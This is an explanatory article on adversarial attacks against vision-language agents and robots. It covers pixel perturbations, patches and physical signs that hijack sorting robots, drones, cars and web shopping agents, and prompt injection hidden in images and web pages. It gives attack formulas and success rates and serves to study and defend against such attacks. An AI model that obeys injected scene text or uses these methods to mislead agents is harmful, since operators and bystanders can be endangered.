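# Adversarial attacks on language-model agents that see and read: pixel perturbations, injected meaning and the evidence for defences

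## How an agent turns images and text into a decision

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of its state over several turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The tools may include a web browser, a code interpreter, a file system or a payment service. An embodied agent also controls a body, such as a robot arm, a car or a drone. Many agents take in pictures as well as text, and anyone who controls part of that input can try to influence what the agent does next.

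A sorting robot is a simple example. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera mounted above a table that held plastic fruit and vegetables and a red, a green and a blue basket. Fruit belongs in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, receives a photograph of the table and an operator's command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. It returns a short structured text that gives the item to pick up, the basket to use, the steps of the movement and a reason. On a working robot, a controller would turn those steps into motion. The researchers left out the motion and scored the plans, which let them study the decision by itself.

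### From photograph to action

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, set out the usual structure of a VLM. The photograph first enters the vision encoder, a neural network that turns the grid of pixels into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. These vectors are embeddings, and training arranges them so that inputs with similar meaning lie close together. A projection module then converts the image embeddings into the form in which the language model represents words. Finally the language model processes the converted image and the operator's command together and generates its answer. In symbols,

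$$h = v(I), \qquad y = f(M(h),\, l(P)),$$

where $I$ is the image, $v$ the vision encoder, $h$ the image embedding, $M$ the projection, $P$ the written command, $l$ the component that encodes text, $f$ the language model and $y$ the text that comes out. Ordinary software outside the model interprets $y$. For the sorting robot $y$ is a plan; for an agent on a computer it is a tool call, a piece of structured text that a program executes as a click, a search or a payment.

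In the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the vision encoder holds only between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. But the language model gets all its information about the table through the encoder, so an error in $h$ easily becomes an error in $y$.

Words in the photograph, such as a label on a crate or a note on the table, reach $h$ the same way as the fruit and the baskets. The operator's command arrives separately, through $P$, but the language model processes it together with $h$ and has to infer from context which words describe the scene and which to obey.

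### CLIP and the shared space of images and words

Many VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP, a model that the company OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, so that one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The measure is cosine similarity,

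$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, raises the similarity of the $N$ pairs that belong together and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ combinations that do not. With the batches of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, this means more than a billion wrong combinations per step. After training, a photograph of a banana lies near the phrase "a photo of a banana". CLIP can then classify a picture without further training: one embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the nearest.

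Text inside a picture often helps to predict the caption, and CLIP learned to read it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single units in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. Writing can therefore affect CLIP in the same way as the object itself. OpenAI describes how the researchers used a unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known example, reproduced by the technology site The Decoder, CLIP took an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and pointed out that they need only pen and paper.

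VLMs built on CLIP inherit such weaknesses along with its abilities. *Robust CLIP* (2024) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that researchers often test, connect CLIP's unmodified encoder to an existing language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) conclude from experiments on LLaVA that the harm done by altered pixels reaches the language model mainly through the vision encoder. If so, replacing the language model would do little to remove the harm. Other encoders may also depend on CLIP. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenCLIP, an open counterpart, learned from two billion image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had filtered.

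It is less clear how much of its image encoder's vulnerability a given VLM inherits. Zini and colleagues tried to make four open VLMs describe one picture as if it were another, chosen at random. With the smallest pixel changes they tested, they succeeded in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Part of that gap may come from the attack, which they had to adapt to each encoder's internal structure, but the gap is too large to treat all VLMs as equally vulnerable.

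### Three designs of agent

A software agent works on screens and documents, taking in screenshots or files and outputting tool calls. It may have access to the user's passwords, email and payment methods, and much of its input comes from strangers.

The sorting robot uses a second design, in which a VLM plans and a separate controller moves the machine. Some drones also work this way. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a VLM combines camera images and flight data into a high-level plan, which a conventional controller then executes. An attacker wants to change this plan, but it exists as text before anything moves, so a person or a program can inspect it.

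A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such intermediate stage. It turns the images and the instruction directly into robot movements, so an attack can target those movements without making the model produce a false sentence. The two robot designs can overlap. For example, DriveLM, a driving system that Burbano and colleagues attacked, answers a chain of questions about the road in words before it issues driving commands.

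Because of these differences, a result for one agent may not hold for another. A captioning program fails if it describes a picture falsely, but a false description affects what a robot does only if it changes the plan and the controller carries that plan out.

### What an outsider can reach

Older attacks on robots went through the network or the operating software, for example by impersonating a component and sending false messages. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle, break into its network or computers, or alter the camera feed, and can only put something where the camera will record it. Such an outsider still has several ways to attack a system like the sorting robot.

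The scene is the most direct route for an attack, because anyone who can walk up to the table can leave a note on it. Samarakoon and colleagues placed a printed note just below the row of baskets, within the camera's view, and needed no access to the software.

An attacker has finer control over an image file than over a physical scene. If the operator shows the robot a reference picture of a new product, downloaded from a supplier's website, the supplier determines every pixel of that input. Someone standing beside the table cannot do this, because distance, lighting and the camera all alter the image the robot receives. Software agents routinely encounter such files, since web pages are full of pictures that other people uploaded.

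The remaining opening for an attacker is displayed text, either on a monitor within the robot's view or in a web page, e-mail or document that a software agent opens. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker can show a message on a removable display and then remove the evidence. Text on a web page may even be invisible to people. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found that hidden instructions on a page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser when it processed that page.

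### Perturbation and semantic injection

An attacker can use these openings in two broad ways. A perturbation attack makes computed changes to pixels that alter the model's output but contain nothing a person could read. Zini and colleagues changed a photograph of a military tank so slightly that it looked the same, and Granite-Vision described it as an ambulance. Their method searches for small changes that move the picture's embedding towards that of a different picture. Semantic injection adds content whose meaning the model interprets. Burbano and colleagues gave DriveLM, running on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, a street scene in which pedestrians were crossing and someone held up a sign with an instruction for the car to go on. DriveLM correctly chose to stop. When the researchers kept the wording but changed the sign's colours, DriveLM chose to drive. An attacker can also inject meaning without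 words by editing what a picture depicts or suggests.

Perturbations have the longer history. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this general kind to spam filters in 2004, and theoretical work on them to 1988. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make classifiers mislabel it. Many of these altered images, which the paper called adversarial examples, also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed both findings to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

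Semantic injection requires a model that can read. In 2021, typographic attacks on CLIP changed the label the model gave an image. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, which aims to change what a system does. They planted instructions in material that a model would retrieve while working for someone else, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They also built an example in which the instructions were inside an image.

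### Goals, knowledge and transfer

An untargeted attack only has to degrade the agent's output, for example by making the sorting robot put the banana in any wrong basket or produce no usable plan. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen result, such as the banana in the red basket. An untargeted attack is enough to cause some harms. A drone that fails to recognise a person below it, for instance, is dangerous whatever it mistakes the person for. Theft through a software agent usually requires a targeted attack, because the money has to go to a particular account.

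Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In practice, access to the model's weights matters most because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) classified 65 works on models that combine text with images, sound or video. Of these, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest lay in between or mixed several assumptions.

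A black-box attacker can still use gradients from another model. The attacker prepares the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then tries it on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a public CLIP encoder as the surrogate against VLMs whose internals the attacker cannot see. The wide use of CLIP and its relatives therefore matters even for closed systems, although an outsider may not know which encoder a closed system contains.

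A "black-box" attacker can still know a lot about the system. The attacker in Burbano and colleagues' study has no access to the model's weights but can query the model beforehand. This attacker also knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its makers gave the model, which is much more than a passer-by with a marker pen would know.

Attackers may also know about the defence and design an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. If the sorting robot blanks out all printed text before the photograph reaches the VLM, an adaptive attacker might look for lettering that the text detector misses, or use a picture in place of words. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A high score against attackers who know nothing of the defence is therefore weak evidence of security.

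### Attack success rate

Studies usually summarise their results as an attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{trials in which the agent does what the attacker intended}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

To apply this definition, researchers have to decide what counts as a trial and what the attacker intended. Samarakoon and colleagues fixed an intended outcome for each of 20 notes. If a note directed everything to the red basket, only a plan that used the red basket counted as a success, not one that mistakenly sent a fruit to the green basket. By this measure the notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, all models from 2024 and 2025. A harmless note with a friendly greeting never produced an attacker's outcome. Each percentage is an average over 1,800 trials with different notes, commands and table layouts. It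 includes notes that never worked and others that worked nearly every time, so it understates what an attacker who knew which notes to use could achieve.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its goal. Zini and colleagues attacked the same four models with both kinds of goal, starting from the same 1,000 photographs. The success rates were between about 2% and 47% when the model had to describe a particular other picture, but at least 93% when its description only had to stop matching the original. Attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision almost never succeeded by the first measure but almost always did by the second.

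The number of attempts matters as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. One published comparison gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. But the new method had 392 responses per request from which to select the best, and the older one had a single response. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability

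$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The two percentages measured different things. The same problem arises for agents, because a robot that acts once on each photograph gives an attacker fewer chances than a web agent that visits the same page every day.

Finally, somebody or something has to judge success. Samarakoon and colleagues could compare the item and the basket in the plan with the intended pair, which leaves little room for error. Zini and colleagues had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and used another language model for it. Such judges make mistakes, and not equally often on every system. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

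$$t\alpha + u(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge is right in 80% of cases on both, but it errs in different directions, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A gap of this size between two models can therefore come entirely from the judge, even within a single study. Comparisons across studies are also affected by differences in goal and number of attempts.

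## Perturbations: pixel changes with no readable message

Suppose an attacker wants the sorting robot to put the banana in the red basket. The attacker may change every pixel of the photograph, but only so slightly that a person notices nothing. If $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change, $P$ the operator's command and $a^*$ the wanted action, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \log p(a^* \mid x+\delta,\, P).$$

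Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. Images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps. For an agent that writes a plan, $p$ is the probability that the model generates that plan. A VLA's action is a set of numbers, so the attacker can instead minimise the distance between the robot's movement and the one they want. An untargeted attacker maximises the distance from the correct movement.

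### Projected gradient descent

Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which needs the model's weights. The attacker begins with no change, or a small random one, and runs the model on the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers also use to train neural networks, then gives the gradient of the wanted action's probability. The attacker raises every pixel value where the gradient is positive and lowers every value where it is negative, always by the same small step. If a value has now moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the attacker sets it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Then the next round begins. In symbols, one round is

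$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(a^* \mid x+\delta_t, P)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. (The method "descends" because programmers usually write it as minimising an error.)

The gradient is reliable only for small changes to the current image, so taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time usually works better than taking one large step. For the same reason, the search can get stuck at an image that is better than similar images but not the best overall. A harmful perturbation may therefore exist even if the search fails to find one.

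### Why invisible changes add up

A linear model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the sorting robot chose between the blue and the red basket with a score

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

taking blue if the score is positive and red if it is negative. The image has 10,000 pixels, and each weight $w_i$ is either 0.01 or −0.01. On the current photograph the score is 1, so the robot chooses blue. The attacker now moves each pixel by 4/255, or about 0.0157, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. A single pixel changes the score by less than 0.0002, but all the pixels push the same way, and together they move it by

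$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 1.57.$$

The score drops to about −0.57 and the robot chooses red.

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.016,$$

and the choice stays the same. Choosing the signs makes the change a hundred times more effective, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of pixels. This is the explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave for adversarial examples in 2014. Real networks are only roughly linear, and only over small changes, so the exact numbers do not carry over. But the example does suggest a check on any perturbation study, which is to try random changes of the same size and see how much damage they do.

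### A seller's photograph and a shopping agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested perturbations on web agents with a tightly restricted attacker. The attacker is an ordinary user of a website, such as a seller, who can alter only the photograph in their own listing. The photograph fills less than 5% of the agent's screenshot, and no pixel value may change by more than 16/256.

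Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. Each task pairs a user's request with a different goal for the attacker. The attacker may want the agent to get an item's price or colour wrong, or to take an action such as adding the seller's item to the basket. A script checks the final state of the site or the agent's answer. The researchers kept only requests that an agent could complete when not under attack, and they started each run on the page with the altered photograph. A real seller would first have to get the agent to open the listing, so success rates in practice would be lower.

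Wu and colleagues' first attack targets the captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main language model. Developers add captioners because these models improve performance, and they often choose open ones, whose weights an attacker can download. Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to change an image's pixels so that the captioner would produce a text of their choice, and 92% of the resulting captions contained that text. An agent built on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and one built on the older GPT-4V did so in 67%.

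A person could read nothing unusual in these photographs, but the captioner in effect turned the perturbation into a written instruction for GPT-4o. When the researchers put such text directly into the listing, without changing the picture, they succeeded in 40% of tasks on GPT-4o. The 31% result therefore depends on two weaknesses, the captioner's sensitivity to pixels and GPT-4o's tendency to follow text from strangers, and is weak evidence about whether an attacker can mislead GPT-4o's own vision.

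The second route assumes that the attacker has none of the agent's weights and must use public CLIP encoders as surrogates. The attacker perturbs the photograph so that its embedding moves closer to that of a false description, such as a phone in another colour, and further from that of the true one. Wu and colleagues did this with four CLIP encoders at once. When GPT-4o captioned each picture separately before acting, 38% of its captions were wrong in the intended way and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. When GPT-4o worked from the screenshot without captions, the attack succeeded in 10%.

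Two further experiments help to explain these lower numbers. In the first, which used an artificial page with four pictures, success ranged from 13%, when the altered picture was small and accompanied by text describing the real item, to 55%, when it was larger and had no such text. An agent on a phone, where a picture can fill much of the screen, may therefore be easier to attack than one on a desktop computer. In the second, GPT-4V gave the attacker's intended false caption for 71% of pictures when the attack used all four surrogate encoders, but for only 9% to 31% when it used one. Wu and colleagues suggest that combining encoders finds directions of attack that different models have in common.

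### When a second look adds a weakness

Developers often let an agent check its own work, which might also stop such attacks. Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of self-checking on the GPT-4o agent with the captioner. In reflection, an evaluator reviews the finished run. If it rejects the result, it writes a comment and the agent tries once more. In tree search, the main model proposes several actions and a value function scores them. The researchers fed the attacked caption to the main model, the checking component or both.

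| Checking component | Only main model attacked | Both attacked | Only checking component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | – |
| Evaluator (reflection) | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function (tree search) | 26% | 38% | 8% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.*

The evaluator, which checks the agent's runs, blocked some attacks when it was given a clean caption, but made the agent less secure than having no check at all when it was given the attacked caption. The compromised evaluator accepted more of the attacker's actions, rejected some correct runs and wrote comments that steered the second attempt towards the attacker's goal. Tree search had a similar problem, since it explores actions that the main model considers unlikely, and a compromised value function can give one of these the highest score.

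The increases of five and seven percentage points are 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, so their exact size is uncertain. The last column is stronger evidence that the added components introduce their own vulnerability, because the main model received only clean captions there. A check seems to help only if it uses information that the attacker cannot alter.

### Changing one object and leaving the scene intact

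Attacks on robots and cars face an additional difficulty because the model has standing instructions that describe its situation, such as driving on a road, and usually reasons in writing before it decides. Many perturbations push the embedding of the whole image away from the original or towards an unrelated picture. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes a driving model that, after such an attack, reported a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby. The model found no connection with driving, so the attacker got an error message instead of a driving decision.

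ADVEDM's attack removes or adds a single object in the model's perception and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. The attacker needs the weights of the vision encoder but not those of the language model. This assumption is plausible because many VLMs use CLIP's encoder.

Encoders of this kind divide an image into small square patches and compute one embedding for each, plus a summary embedding for the whole picture. To remove a truck, the attack first compares every patch with the text embedding of "truck" and marks the most similar ones. It then searches for a perturbation that minimises

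$$w_1 \cos(c', t) \;-\; w_2 \cos(p'_{\text{obj}},\, p_{\text{blank}}) \;-\; w_3 \cos(A'p'_{\text{rest}},\, A\,p_{\text{rest}}).$$

The first term moves $c'$, the summary embedding of the altered image, away from $t$, the embedding of the word "truck". The second term makes the marked patches $p'_{\text{obj}}$ resemble those of a copy in which the truck is blanked out. The third keeps the remaining patches close to their original values, with each patch multiplied by its attention weight $A$, which reflects how much the encoder uses it. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ balance the three terms. To add an object, the attack picks an area of background and makes its patches resemble those of a generated picture of the object.

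On ordinary photographs, the removal attack left about 67% of the other objects in the model's description. Without the third term, the share fell to about 35%.

In one street scene, the traffic light was green and a truck was driving ahead. Given the original image, the model planned to go straight and keep a safe distance. After the removal attack, it recognised the green light but not the truck, and concluded that it could accelerate. When the attack added a pedestrian instead, the model planned to brake. Both decisions were reasonable for the scene the model perceived, and a controller would carry them out.

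On two sets of 100 road images, ADVEDM produced the expected wrong decision in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases by removing an object, and in 71.5% and 76.3% by adding one, averaged over four models. Three general attacks produced it in only 14% to 20% of cases. On a simple description task with 1,000 photographs, the same general attacks had succeeded in 74% to 85% of cases, slightly more often than ADVEDM. They hid the target object along with nearly everything else in the image. On 100 photographs of objects on a desk, with instructions for a robot arm, ADVEDM succeeded in 68.8% of cases by removing an object and in 64.5% by adding one.

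Part of the gap arises because an attack counts as successful only if it produces a valid decision of a particular kind. An attacker who wants to steer a car or a robot needs such a decision, but one who only wants to stop it might be content with an error message.

ADVEDM also tests the removal attack without access to the victim's encoder, using four public encoders as surrogates and doubling the permitted change. The attack still succeeded on 55% to 60% of ordinary photographs shown to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, although many other perturbations fail to transfer to commercial models. The test measured only the models' descriptions, not how often the attack would have changed a decision.

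### Attacks on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces no written plan, so an attacker does not have to keep one coherent. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. They optimised patches, small areas in which the attacker may choose any colours, to push the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. With a patch on the robot's arm, the robot failed at every task. With a patch that looked like a small object in the scene, it failed in about 75% of trials.

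With ordinary, unoptimised image noise, failure rates were between 48% and 85%. The noise was clearly visible, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the linear example. "Salt-and-pepper" noise, the most harmful kind, turns scattered pixels black or white. OpenVLA also fails some of these tasks without interference, and the reported rates include those failures. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the damage from the object patch came from its computed pattern and how much from the presence of something unfamiliar.

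In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a 25-centimetre-wide square patch with an optimised pattern under an object that a simulated robot had to handle. As a control, they tested a random pattern in the same place. They computed the optimised pattern on FastWAM, a model that chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. The pattern was designed to make the model's internal representation just before the action differ as much as possible from the normal one. They then used the same pattern, without adapting it, on four other models, including π0 and a newer version of OpenVLA.

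Those four models completed 93% to 99% of tasks without a patch, 76% to 92% with the random patch and 24% to 50% with the optimised ones. An unfamiliar mat on the table therefore did some harm, but the optimised pattern caused most of the loss. The random patch did much more damage on FastWAM, cutting success from 95.5% to 62%. Without the random-patch control, a reader might have attributed the whole drop to the attack.

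The attacker could also choose which object the robot failed to handle, though not what the robot did instead. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from the first object to the second. The robots then completed at most 3.3% of these tasks, and in close to 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly.

Making a robot do something specific is harder, because the robot acts on a stream of images and the movement an attacker should aim for changes from moment to moment. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an extra network to look at each camera frame and propose a small shift of the next movement, for example towards a person. They then used projected gradient descent to search for pixel changes that would produce the shifted movement. They counted an attack as successful if the robot broke a safety rule derived from an international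 standard for robots that work near people, such as by bringing a knife too close to someone or moving a cup too fast.

On two robot models, ACT and Baku, both much smaller than OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 56% of simulated trials on average. In an ablation test, success fell from 50% to 10% when the researchers pushed the movement in random directions instead of using the extra network. It also fell to 10% when they computed the perturbation on a substitute model and transferred it to ACT. Liu and colleagues' patches transferred far better, probably in part because they were large and visible, and because any failure of the task counted as a successful attack.

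### Cameras, printers and lighting

Almost all of these results assume that the model receives exactly the pixels the attacker computed. For a robot, this requires access to the data between the camera and the model. Huang and colleagues list a manipulated camera, the robot's memory and its wireless link to a remote server as possible entry points. They also perturbed recorded images, computed the resulting movements and replayed these on a real robot arm, which in 4 of 10 trials pointed a knife at a nearby person and approached. This shows that the altered movements are dangerous on real hardware, but the perturbation was never captured by a camera. ADVEDM likewise altered digital images and left physical versions to future work. An attacker with such access could replace the whole image, but an operator watching the video would probably miss a faint perturbation.

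Someone who can only put things in front of the camera has a much harder task. A change of four brightness steps is smaller than the differences that a printer, a shadow or the camera's automatic exposure can introduce. The camera also sees the printed pattern at an angle and from a changing distance, so its pixels no longer line up with the computed ones. Physical attacks therefore give up invisibility. They use strong colours in a limited area and look for a pattern $q$ that works on average over many conditions:

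$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\,J(x \oplus T(q))\,\big],$$

where $T$ is a random change of angle, size or lighting, $x \oplus T(q)$ is the scene with the changed pattern in it and $J$ measures the harm to the robot's performance. Liu and colleagues used this method with random rotation, brightness and contrast. They also calculated how the patch would look from each of the robot's two cameras and which parts the objects would cover.

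Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface of a small ball, three centimetres in radius, under similar variations. They changed the whole texture slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, compared how the robot performed and kept the direction that hurt performance more. This took about a week of computing and did not require the model's gradients. In simulation the ball reduced the success rates of π0 and another model, RDT, by 31% to 40% on average over 13 tasks. In scenes with random lighting and clutter, success fell to about 2%, but such scenes are difficult even without a ball. Yang and colleagues also tried the ball on a real two-armed robot and report a transfer rate from simulation to reality of 81% to 82%, which describes how well the effect carried over, not the share of tasks that the robot failed.

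Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and found that both versions disrupted a real robot. Their simulations suggest that the attack is also limited by the patch's position. The five models completed 24% to 50% of tasks when the patch lay under the object the robot had to pick up, and 50% to 91% when it lay elsewhere on the table. An attacker therefore has to know which object the robot will pick up and put a conspicuous patch beneath it.

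A faint perturbation in a photograph that a seller uploads to a website can reach a software agent almost intact, because the image is not printed or photographed again on the way, unless the operator cleans incoming images or uses a hardened encoder. The site or the agent may resize the image, but Wu and colleagues found that the size at which GPT-4V received it hardly affected their attack through CLIP.

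## Readable instructions placed in a robot's surroundings

Printing, distance and changing light destroy most faint perturbations, but a printed word survives them as long as the camera can resolve its letters. An attacker who can only put objects in front of a robot may therefore do better with written text than with a computed pattern.

### Why a sign can act as a command

A planner built on a VLM processes the operator's command and any words in the photograph in one context, the sequence of text and image vectors from which it generates its answer. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks who wrote a sentence or whether the writer had authority over the robot. Developers train these models to follow instructions and to use whatever is in a scene to work out what a task requires, so the model can treat a note beside the baskets both as an instruction and as information about the task.

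The model gets some clues to where a sentence came from, and *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested how much they help. A simulated kitchen robot had to put three foods in a fridge. Its planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received the task and a list of the robot's observations as separate fields of one written prompt. The researchers then added text to one of these fields, telling the robot to break a mug and an egg. The robot carried out 20% of the attacker's steps when a plain instruction was among the observations and 50% when it was in the task, so the planner apparently gave less weight to text from the scene. This protection disappeared when the text included a pretext, such as a hygiene warning about the two objects. The robot then carried out 70% of the steps when the text was in the observations and 60% when it was in the task. Each figure comes from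 only five runs, so the ten-point difference means little.

Making robots ignore all text in a scene would avoid the problem, but many robots need to read text to do their work. Burbano and colleagues point out that cars need to understand the signs that road workers hold up, which are not in any map or list of approved signs. Samarakoon and colleagues could stop every note by covering the text in the photograph, because their sorting robot can recognise a banana without a label, but a robot that handles medicine bottles needs to read the labels.

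### How CHAI searches for a sign

Holding up a board with a written instruction often fails. The driving system DriveLM, for example, correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign. An attacker therefore has to find wording and an appearance that work. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) leaves this choice to a language model, which receives a picture, a question about it and the correct answer, then picks a plausible wrong answer and a place to write it. An image generator paints the words into the scene so that they look natural. In a preliminary test on 100 pictures, words misled the vision-language model most often when they were a possible answer to the question and also fitted the scene. The researchers also printed some of the texts and placed them in real scenes, and photographs of those scenes misled GPT-4o.

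SceneTAP plans a separate text for each picture, so the attacker has to know what the model will see. Nobody can know this exactly for a moving robot. CHAI, the method of Burbano and colleagues, instead looks for one sign that works from many viewpoints. If $I_1, \dots, I_n$ are pictures of the kind of scene that the robot will encounter, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{w,\,c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,F(P,\; I_i \oplus S(w,c)) = y_i^*\,\big].$$

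Here $S(w,c)$ is a sign with wording $w$ and appearance $c$, $I_i \oplus S(w,c)$ is picture $I_i$ with the sign in it, $P$ is the text the robot's makers give the model, $F$ is the whole VLM and $y_i^*$ is the output the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that output and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures on which the sign works.

CHAI searches for effective text using only the target model's answers. Projected gradient descent cannot solve this problem, because the attacker has no access to the weights and words do not change in small steps. CHAI first narrows down the wording. A second language model receives a description of the robot's task and the attacker's goal and proposes a short phrase. CHAI inserts the phrase into the pictures in plain, high-contrast lettering, queries the target model and reports the score to the second model, which proposes a different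 phrase. After up to ten phrases, CHAI searches over wording and appearance together, using the cross-entropy method. It draws many combinations of phrase and colours at random, keeps those that work on the most pictures and makes similar combinations more likely in the next draw.

CHAI could also vary the size, font and position of a sign, but Burbano and colleagues searched only over wording and colours to save queries. Their version that used the gradients of an open model performed about as well as the black-box search, so keeping a model's weights secret seems to offer little protection against this kind of attack.

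The attacker needs to query the target beforehand, which might be difficult with a private system. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes this requirement. Its method fixes the wording in advance, then looks for places in the surroundings that a VLM is likely to attend to and where the text would not look out of place.

### What the optimised signs achieved

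Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, an open model with eight billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Landing:** a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. The sign is on the crowded roof and is meant to attract the drone.
- **Driving:** DriveLM chooses what a car should do next, and the sign is meant to produce a different, unsafe action.
- **Tracking:** CloudTrack, a program that finds objects in a drone's video, looks for a police car. The attacker puts lettering on an ordinary car.

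The driving images were real street photographs, and those for the other two tasks came from a simulator. The researchers inserted the signs digitally in all three tasks. Only the driving sign is strictly a command. The landing sign is a claim about safety, and the tracking sign is a false label. A planner may act on any of them if the words seem to answer the question it has to decide.

| Task | Model | Pictures used in the search | New pictures | New pictures, no sign |
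|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

*How often the model gave the output that the attacker wanted, in the experiments of Burbano and colleagues.*

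Burbano and colleagues also give a higher peak of 95.5% for tracking, but no entry in their results tables exceeds 92.5%, and the maximum in their 2026 conference slides is 92%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) repeats the 95.5% figure.

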